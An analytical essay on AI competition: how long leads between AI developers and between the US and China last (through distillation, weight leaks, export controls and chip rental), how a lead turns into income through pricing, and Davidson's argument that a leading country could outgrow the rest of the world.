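A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anybody who has them can run, modify and build on the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Abiri notes that developers openly released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. The leading American companies now keep the weights of their best models private, so open weights rarely give away the leader's newest capabilities, but they do bring every other company and country up to the level of the best open model.

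A developer that releases its model weights gains users but gives up much of the income. Most Chinese developers release theirs, and 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of the six leading ones at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Chinese developers do sometimes hold weights back, as when Z.ai delayed releasing those of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

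People who change jobs take knowledge with them. A contract can forbid a researcher to pass on a particular secret, but Abiri points out that trade secret law does not cover general skill and experience, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. He cites a finding that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. A company can raise pay to keep researchers. It can also let each researcher see only part of the work, but this slows collaboration.

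Staff moves probably spread knowledge more between American companies than from the United States to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. However, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web (2026), so the United States may have fewer newcomers to draw on.

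Theft can be more abrupt. In 2023, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal AI work, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, where other developers soon built many versions of it. A thief who steals the leader's weights immediately has its current model, however large the lead was. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and will fall behind again unless it can also make the next improvement. Better security slows the leader's own researchers by restricting their access to material they need for work.

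### What holds a lead in place

Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Its figures for the gap are consistent with each doubling of the American advantage in chips adding about three and a quarter months to the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months. If distillation has the same effect as quadrupling China's chips, the advantage falls to fourfold, or six and a half months.

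| Effective advantage in computing power | Expected lead |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 10 months |
| 16 times | 13 months |
| 32 times | 16 months |

This inference rests on only a few rounded estimates, but each further month of lead seems to take more additional chips than the last. Going from 16 to 32 times as many chips would add about three months, the same as going from 2 to 4 times as many.

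Governments protect this advantage mainly through export controls. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. They also bar Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best chips to Chinese companies.

The controls have large gaps. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers supply other chips. The largest channel is renting, because the rules do not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard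 drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Enforcement can help. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, its government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Abiri doubts that export controls keep a lead for long. The controls cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, and they pushed Chinese companies to stockpile chips, develop their own and find ways to use fewer. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among those affected. But the lead depends on how much computing power reaches Chinese AI developers, and a company can innovate more while having far fewer chips than its rivals. Anthropic argues that people mistake the results of distillation for proof that Chinese developers have innovated around the controls, and that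 distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in the controls, but the 13-month estimate supports its argument.

Money helps the leader buy chips and staff. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web put American spending at 23 times China's, but cautioned that this ratio may exaggerate the real difference.

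User data protects a lead less than it may seem to. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot, the most popular in China, has monthly users, and their conversations may show OpenAI where its models fail. But much of the data that now matters is for sale. Qian notes that developers in both countries first train on much the same internet text, and that recent gains come increasingly from later training on specialised tasks. Chinese developers buy some of these tasks.

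AI could also make secrets easier to keep by replacing human researchers, who might leave or talk and so help a rival. But more of the company's research ability would then be in its models' weights, so stealing the weights once could give a rival something like a whole research staff.

### How large the leads are

Among the top American developers, leads are short. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its index, against a previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. To convert the 5-point lead into time, divide it by the pace of progress. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is about 1.17 points a month, so

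lead = 5 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 4.3 months of progress.

About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The four-month gap closed so quickly because OpenAI had been building the new model all along, and the earlier comparison was with a model it was about to replace. Expressing a gap in months shows how much ordinary progress it represents, which can be very different from the time a rival needs to close it.

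The figure also depends on how fast the index is rising and on errors in the scores. If the index were now rising twice as fast, 5 points would equal about two months. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, an uncertainty range of 155 to 166, which is about twice as wide as Fable 5.2's lead.

American developers have a longer lead over Chinese ones. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Tests by the United States government give similar results. Its evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, Inc. Russia reported. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

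The gap looks almost closed on other measures. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the best Chinese models were only 3% behind in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The estimate was based on LiveBench, a test on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The AI Index put the gap at 2.7%.

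These percentages do not necessarily contradict the estimates in months. On Epoch AI's trend, a model six and a half months behind would be about 7.6 points behind the frontier, which is 4% of 174. A small percentage gap can therefore represent half a year of progress, depending on the test's scale. Months are more useful for bargaining because they show how long the leader will have something the follower lacks.

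The gap may now be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could grow to nine months as American companies and officials restrict distillation and chip rental. On an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The previous Kimi model scored 60 in August on an index of the same name, so the test probably changed in between, and the two sets of scores can't be read as a trend.

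Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The lag was three months in October 2025. At a rate of 14 points a year, however, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months.

The difference arises partly because models come out in jumps. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, three days before OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. On the trend, the gap between those scores equals six and a half months. But the first closed model to beat 151.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had come out only five months before K2.6, with a score of 153.5. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that comparing a lagging model with the next frontier model above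 or below it will over- or underestimate the gap, and prefers to fit smooth lines through both sides' scores. Differences of a month or two between published estimates therefore mean little.

### What public scores miss

The largest omission is unreleased models. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, while the follower releases its models as soon as they are ready. A public gap of six and a half months would then be a real gap of nine and a half. The hidden part of the lead is also the least likely to leak, because a rival cannot distil a model it cannot query and may not know what the model can do. An unreleased model brings in no sales, but the leader can use it for research.

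Safety restrictions can also make a leader look weaker. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the system handed roughly 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so part of the score measured the older model.

Benchmark scores can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The scores are real, but the gains may not carry over to other work, and Interconnects judged the model GLM-5.3 likely to be narrower than its American rivals. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run.

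### Whether a lead can last

Abiri argues that leads in AI last only months, relying heavily on how fast scores have converged. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules for speed might still be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, but doubts that it would.

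Those scores converged, but Chinese models did not catch up. China was unusually close in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, and any gap on a test shrinks as both sides approach full marks. Nearly two years later, Chinese models are still about six and a half months behind. A given capability spreads within about half a year, yet the United States has stayed ahead since 2023. Distillation helps explain both facts, because a distilled model can come close to the original but rarely surpasses it.

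The number of followers also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones. If one of the Chinese companies fails or loses access to chips, another can become the nearest rival, so the leader cannot secure its position by defeating a single competitor.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the opposing view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems do most of the research needed to improve AI, any gap between the leader and the rest grows at an increasing rate, so a company that crosses this threshold with even a small lead would become impossible to catch. Anthropic similarly claimed in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone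 to catch up in later cycles.

But the gap in capability can grow while the gap in months stays the same, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. The gap in months grows only if the leader improves faster than the follower will when it reaches the same stage.

Automating research would turn an advantage in chips into an advantage in research labour. A leader with 16 times the computing power could run up to 16 times as many AI researchers and give them more experiments to do. At the same time, secrecy and better defences would cut the follower off from the leader's ideas. Research now also depends on people, and a small team can make a lot of progress with public ideas and copied outputs. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

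But 16 times as many researchers would not make progress 16 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research because ideas become harder to find. The leader would meet the harder problems first, and the follower could still benefit from whatever leaked. As Kokotajlo's correction implied, much depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own research rather than from discoveries that everyone shares.

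A leader may also use up its lead on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if democracies slowed their AI development by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer lead how much of a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

So far, rivals have matched commercial products within months, which supports Abiri on those products. This is much weaker evidence about research that a company does with models it never releases. If automated research were already making leads last longer, the gap in months should be growing. An increase to nine months would fit that explanation, but tighter limits on chips and distillation could explain it just as well.

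## How a lead becomes income, and how much of the gain customers keep

Selling access to a better model is the most direct way for a leader to improve its disagreement payoff. The price depends on how much better the model is than the next best one, so it can be far less than the model is worth to its users.

Suppose the best model saves a customer $100 on a task, compared with paying staff to do it. A rival model saves $80 and is nearly free. The customer can keep about $80 by using the rival, so it will pay at most about $20 for the leader's model. It still keeps $80 of the $100, even though the leader's model does all the work. If the rival charged $10, the customer would keep only $70 by using it, and the leader could charge up to $30. In general,

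highest price = rival's price + (leader's saving − rival's saving).

Several followers with similar models will usually undercut one another until their price is close to the cost of running a model. Customers therefore benefit from this competition even if they never buy from a follower.

With no rival, the leader could charge almost $100, but only if it knew what each customer would pay. Suppose three customers would save $100, $60 and $30. The best single price is $60. The first two customers buy, which earns the leader $120 and leaves the first customer with $40, and the third does not buy. If the leader could set a separate price for each customer, it would take nearly all of the $190. Developers partly do this by charging for each token (a small unit of text, code or images), so heavier users pay more. A customer large enough to negotiate would keep more of its saving, because the leader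 also loses if there is no sale. Under Nash's rule, the two would split the $100 evenly.

### How speed changes the premium

Suppose each doubling of a model's capability saves the customer another $10 on a project, and the only rival model is nearly free and six months behind.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 6 months | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25 | $2.50 |
| 6 months | 1 | $10 |
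| 1 month | 6 | $60 |

The premium grows with speed only if the lead stays at six months. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, as in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the lead in the bottom row is one month and the premium is still $10. Once the follower catches up, the premium is zero at any speed.

A model also cannot save more than a task costs, so once the follower's model does a task perfectly, the leader can charge no premium for it, however much better the leader is at other tasks. The income from a lead therefore comes mostly from tasks that the follower cannot yet do. If the leader's time horizon is 27 hours and the follower's is eight and a half, the leader is nearly a monopolist on 20-hour tasks but can charge almost nothing extra on one-hour tasks. With a six-month lead, each kind of task stays profitable for the leader for about six months. Faster progress makes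 more kinds profitable at the same time.

Reliability can also justify a large difference in price. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) compared models by their cost per completed task, counting retries. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, costing $0.20. If each failure also takes $5 of staff time to notice and clear up, the average cost rises to $5.20, so a model that always succeeded could charge up to 52 times as much per attempt. PitchBook's estimate assumes that each retry has a fresh chance of success. This makes cheap models look better than they are, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again.

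The pricing rule assumes that the rival has room for more customers. If its data centres are full, the customers it turns away have no alternative, and the leader can charge them more than the difference in quality. Computing power may be that scarce now, since Anthropic has told investors that its customers want more of it than the company can supply.

### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured only about 2.2% of the gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to customers through lower prices. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains that Nordhaus counted as innovators' gains only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. In his model, these profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the gain innovators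 capture in the first year, and how quickly that share shrinks as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the idea.

He estimated that inventors keep 7% of the gain in the first year and that this share shrinks by 20% a year. An innovation that saves society $100 every year would then bring its inventor $7 at first, about $2.30 after five years and less than $1 after ten. These figures average over very different industries. Drug companies have strong patents and may keep a large fraction, whereas knowledge about weather forecasting is public and brings its discoverers almost nothing.

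Nordhaus applied the same estimates to the internet boom. If technology companies could capture 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. He estimated that they could capture only $400 billion, and suggested that investors had overestimated how much the companies would keep. The same arithmetic gives AI investors reason to worry. Anthropic set a price range for its November share sale that valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and then sold the shares above that range. If all of that value had to come from extra profits, and Anthropic kept 2.2% of the gain it created, the total gain would have to exceed $45 trillion.

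AI companies might keep a larger share than this. In the long run, extra profits in a model like Nordhaus's settle at

share of sales = first-year share × productivity growth ÷ erosion rate.

With productivity growing at 2% a year, this is 7% × 2% ÷ 20%, or 0.7% of sales. If AI raised productivity growth to 20% a year and nothing else changed, the share would be 7%, because more of the total gain would be recent and competitors would have had less time to copy it. But if copying also became ten times faster, the share would still be 0.7%. AI followers already seem to copy much faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year, which reduces the share the leader keeps.

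Nordhaus thought innovators in software and similar industries might keep even less of the gains than other innovators, partly because information is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. This reasoning applies only in part to AI. Copying a model may be cheap, but every answer uses chips and electricity, so a follower that has copied the model still needs a great deal of hardware to serve many customers. A developer can also use its AI to compete directly with its customers and keep gains it would otherwise have passed on to them.

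### One AI company or several

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson considers a case where one country is far ahead in AI but most factories are elsewhere. In his example, American AI systems show German workers how to use their existing machines to build better technology, such as robots. The American companies supply mental work, while Germany supplies manual labour, machines and raw materials. Both sides gain a lot from working together.

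Suppose a factory earns $100 million a year without an AI and $300 million with it, and the AI costs $5 million a year to run.

| Who offers AI | Price | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Nearly $200 million | Almost nothing |
| Two companies, equally good | About $5 million | About $195 million |
| Two companies, one better | Up to $55 million | At least $145 million |

In the last row, the weaker AI raises the factory's earnings to only $250 million. The United States could be equally far ahead of Germany in all three cases, but the gap between the best AI company and the next one willing to sell to Germans differs. Davidson concludes that a single American company might take most of the gains from trade, while several competing companies might leave most of them to the German owners.

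The American government could stop the companies from competing, for example by banning sales abroad. Davidson notes that this would cost them a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese developers. He leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories, which would put them on both sides of the bargain.

Factory owners might not keep their share either. If every factory gets the same cheap AI, competition between them passes much of the gain to their customers. If robots can build more factories, land, energy and minerals become the scarce inputs, and their owners can charge more. Workers gain while AI depends on human manual labor, but the robots they help build could later replace them.

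A supplier that is hard to replace has more bargaining power than an ordinary factory. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and wait for the second-place company to catch up. If the takeoff lasted ten years, ASML would lose little by waiting six months. In a fast takeoff, the same wait could mean missing most of the growth, and the leader might meanwhile find a way to do without ASML.

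A fast takeoff makes Davidson's single-seller case more likely, because one company can be far ahead of its competitors for a while. If takeoff is slow, several companies will probably have AI good enough to compete for the factory's business.

### Who earns the money now

Nvidia earns much more from AI than AI developers do. It reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in their latest quarter.

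| Company | Revenue, latest quarter | Operating result | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | +$77.5 billion | +$67 |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$109 |

The OpenAI figures come from press accounts of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarised. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

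Anthropic profits from running models for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After also paying for marketing and fees to the companies that resell its models, it kept 66 cents. It spent most of this on the computing power and staff needed to develop its next models, and still made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months.

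OpenAI keeps a smaller share of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its service. This share, its gross margin, fell from 42% in 2025 to 39% in the first quarter of 2026 (张, 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*). The two companies' margins may not be directly comparable, partly because only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay.

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so its chips sell for about four times what they cost to provide. As with AI models, the price can be this high because customers have no equally good alternative in sufficient quantity. Anthropic is trying to change this by also using chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, but these suppliers have bargaining power too. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Both companies and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

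A developer that needs more chips quickly is in a particularly weak bargaining position. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This spending and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations were the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss. Part of the income from Anthropic's lead therefore went to the owners of spare data centres.

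Customers also seem to leave when a lead narrows. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed much of the slowdown to a period in which customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown could also reflect a seasonal dip, or demand for AI coding tools approaching its limit, a possibility raised in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Still, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) lists as a risk that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. It also lists the company's reliance on five customers for about a quarter of its revenue, and each of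 those five could probably negotiate.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the price would fall to between a third and a half of its starting level in six months, roughly the time a follower needs to catch up.

The price of the best models has not fallen in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares prices from 2020 to 2026 and finds that the cheapest class of models halved in price every 1.1 years and the middle class every 1.55 years, while flagship models showed no clear trend. Models that reason through a problem before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't. The pricing rule would predict this pattern if, each time followers match a leader's product, the leader replaces it with one they haven't yet matched.

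Older models lose most of this advantage. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that in July 2026 the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. By then GPT-5.2 was about seven months old, and OpenAI had released better models, which presumably carried a larger premium over open models.

Competition is also pushing prices down among the leading American developers. In July, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its smaller GPT-5.6 models, one by 20% and the other by 80%. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, about 3.5% of the quarter's total. It said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, had reduced the cost of a typical task by about 40% without reducing its margins. If it had no competitors,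 Anthropic could have kept that saving.

None of these companies reports what its customers gain, because that depends on what the work would have cost otherwise. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, which is an indirect sign of their gain. Most of them are free to leave, so they presumably think they are keeping a good part of the benefit.

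### Selling the best model or keeping it

A developer can sell a new model and use it for its own research at the same time. The two uses conflict because serving customers takes chips that the developer's researchers also want, and because access to the model lets rivals distil it and use it in their own research.

Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing spending to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Each dollar of that brought in almost $7 of revenue, and customers wanted more, so Anthropic was giving up sales to do research, though extra customers might have paid less than the average. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

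Anthropic probably has reason to keep selling its services instead of using all its chips for research. Selling nothing would have given its researchers about 37% more computing power. If doubling computing power makes research 40% faster, 37% more makes it about 17% faster, which adds one month to the lead over six months. But Anthropic would have given up $16.3 billion in revenue, nearly twice its entire computing bill for the half-year. In their analysis of AI improving itself, Cunningham and colleagues include the effect of higher income, which pays for more chips and data and so relieves shortages that would otherwise slow research.

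Takeoff speed changes this calculation because chips take time to arrive. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In a multi-year takeoff, today's revenue pays for chips that arrive in time to be useful. In a three-month takeoff, it can buy only the capacity others are willing to rent out immediately, and they can charge a great deal for it. The extra month of lead is also worth more in a fast takeoff. If capability doubles every six months, a one-month lead makes the leader 1.12 times as capable as its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable.

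A leader might also be able to afford to stop selling for a short time, long enough for a fast takeoff but much too short for a slow one. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold its shares, and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion for the quarter. At that rate the money would last about two years, but it would probably last closer to one, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year.

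A company has to decide whether to keep selling without knowing how fast takeoff will be. If it stops and takeoff is slow, it will lose its customers to rivals. If it keeps selling and takeoff is fast, rivals will have been able to copy its best model when copying does the most harm.

A leader can compromise by selling a slightly older model. Suppose it is nine months ahead and sells a model that is three months old. If capability doubles every six months and each doubling is worth $10, the leader's premium falls from $15 to $10. Rivals can then distil only the older model, and the leader has a private one that is 1.4 times as capable. If capability instead doubles every month, the private model is 8 times as capable as the one on sale. In a fast takeoff, customers might therefore have access to the leader's AI and still be far behind the leader.

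Developers can also restrict who may buy. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two variants of the same model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research, Observer reported. The choice of fields suggests that Anthropic was more worried about misuse than about copying. PitchBook found a published list price for the earlier Mythos 5, so there is also little sign that Anthropic uses the restriction to set a separate price for each buyer.

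Selling to only a few customers could be very profitable for an AI company with a technical lead. If every German factory has the same AI, competition forces them to pass on much of the saving to their customers. A factory that is the only one to have it can keep the saving and take business from the others, so it would pay much more for access. The AI company could then earn more by selling to one buyer in each industry than by selling to all of them, and the buyers' customers would get less of the gain.

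## How a lead could become most of the world's output

Competition limits what a leader can earn by selling AI. A leading country might gain much more by growing faster than everyone else for long enough to produce most of the world's output. Davidson argues this in his Forethought essay, though he calls it speculative.

### Why the larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

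Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. Today a country cannot use extra output to get many more workers, but it could then build more machines that do the work of people. Those machines would produce more output, which would pay for more machines, so the growth rate would keep rising. The rest of Davidson's argument depends on this acceleration, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

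He illustrates the argument with the same hyperbolic curve that appeared earlier for accelerating AI progress, now applied to a country's output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t).

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast. In the table below, the leader starts with 60% of combined output and initially grows at 3% a year.

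| Years | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 98% |

The follower's output nearly triples, so it ends up richer than it started, but its share falls from 40% to 2%.

A lead can become most of the world's output only if growth becomes very fast. Davidson calculates that an economy 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead of it at today's 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years equal seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces over 99% of the combined total. This calculation assumes steady growth, so it overstates the gap while growth is still accelerating. On the hyperbolic curve, a leader two years from its next doubling is only about five times as large as the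 follower. It produces 99% of the combined total when its next doubling is about a month away. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

### A majority of world output

The curve treats each country as if it grew only from its own resources. Countries that trade grow together, so Davidson applies the curve to trading blocs instead. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else kept trading, the other 75% would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. The United States would probably have too little leverage to bargain for a larger share, because without a deal its share would shrink towards zero. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must first produce more than half of world output.

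AI itself might provide that majority. Davidson compares this to Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 72% of world output. The same increase would raise China's share from about 20% to about two-thirds.

The analogy only weakly supports these numbers. The period starts more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, which can therefore explain only part of the rise. Britain also started from 1%, so an eightfold increase still left 92% of world output elsewhere. An eightfold increase for the United States would require it to produce more than twice as much as the rest of the world combined.

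An alliance could produce most of the world's output without any increase in its members' shares. On Davidson's figures, the European Union produces about 15% of world output, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Adding the United States brings the total to 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority if Australia left.

But no country or alliance makes everything it needs. Chip production alone involves many essential steps in different countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could still outgrow the others. It could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to separate to get a deal that kept trade going and still left it on course to dominate. He thinks a leader might well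 accept the loss, because it would not last long if output were doubling every year or every week.

The length of the recovery depends on when the leader stops trading. On Davidson's curve, an economy that loses two-thirds of its output grows at a third of its former rate, and regaining the loss takes four times as long as its next doubling would have taken. An economy growing at 30% a year would need nearly seven years to recover, while one that was about to double in three weeks would need about twelve weeks. These figures could be too high, because rebuilding a known process may be quicker than ordinary growth. Still, a leader clearly loses much less time by separating late in a fast takeoff than early in a slow one.

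In the short run, the leader's threat to stop trading is also weaker than one might expect from its majority of world output. Suppose total output is 100 with trade, of which the leader receives 60. Without trade, the leader would produce 20 and the follower 13. Nash's rule then gives the leader about 53, less than the 60 it already receives. The leader's main advantage comes later, if it learns to make what it used to import. The follower then has almost nothing left to offer, so the leader gains little from a deal.

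### Copying, and the fear of being next

Davidson is least sure about diffusion. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. A country trying to outgrow the world would have to stop others from catching up this way. Besides preventing the leaks that AI developers already face, it would have to keep chips, robots and other physical products away from anyone who might reverse-engineer them.

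The leading country would also have to act against the interests of its own companies. When an American company sells advanced technology to a German one, both gain. Other countries gain too, because they learn something about how to make it without paying for that knowledge. The American government could in principle charge them, but that would take a lot of coordination. More realistically, it would have to ban many profitable sales. Americans would then be poorer than they could have been, but would have a larger share of world output.

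This is even harder because most factories are abroad. People in other countries would probably build most of the first advanced robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in the same places.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he does not know whether it would make one. He sees two groups that might. A small group could seize power in the United States, use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade that would spread technology. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chips to AI itself, to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

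An alliance that succeeded could also be split by a smaller bloc of its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. The American alliance above is especially vulnerable to this problem. The United States would produce 49.5% of the alliance's output, so it could form a majority with any one partner and outgrow the others.

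Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together, and that members might use AI to make promises they could not later break. A single country is less likely to split, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. So a country with its own majority could probably pursue the strategy more easily than an alliance, though an alliance could assemble a majority sooner.

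### Claiming the resources of space

A country could also gain a larger share of world output by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Its share of output would depend on how countries divided the solar system. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar system, its share would stay the same. Other countries might try to stop it from claiming more, unless it could convincingly promise to respect their sovereignty.

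Even proportional claims could matter a great deal, though. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology will eventually approach its limits, other countries will catch up, and that share will shrink. But if the country has claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, it will still have far more resources than the others after they catch up.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first country or company to start building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar panels orbiting the Sun, would get much more than a proportional share. Machines would build the panels from asteroids, and the panels would power more mining. In an earlier plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which used material from Mercury, 99% of the mining takes place in the last four of 31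 years. A small head start could therefore become a large difference in energy near the end.

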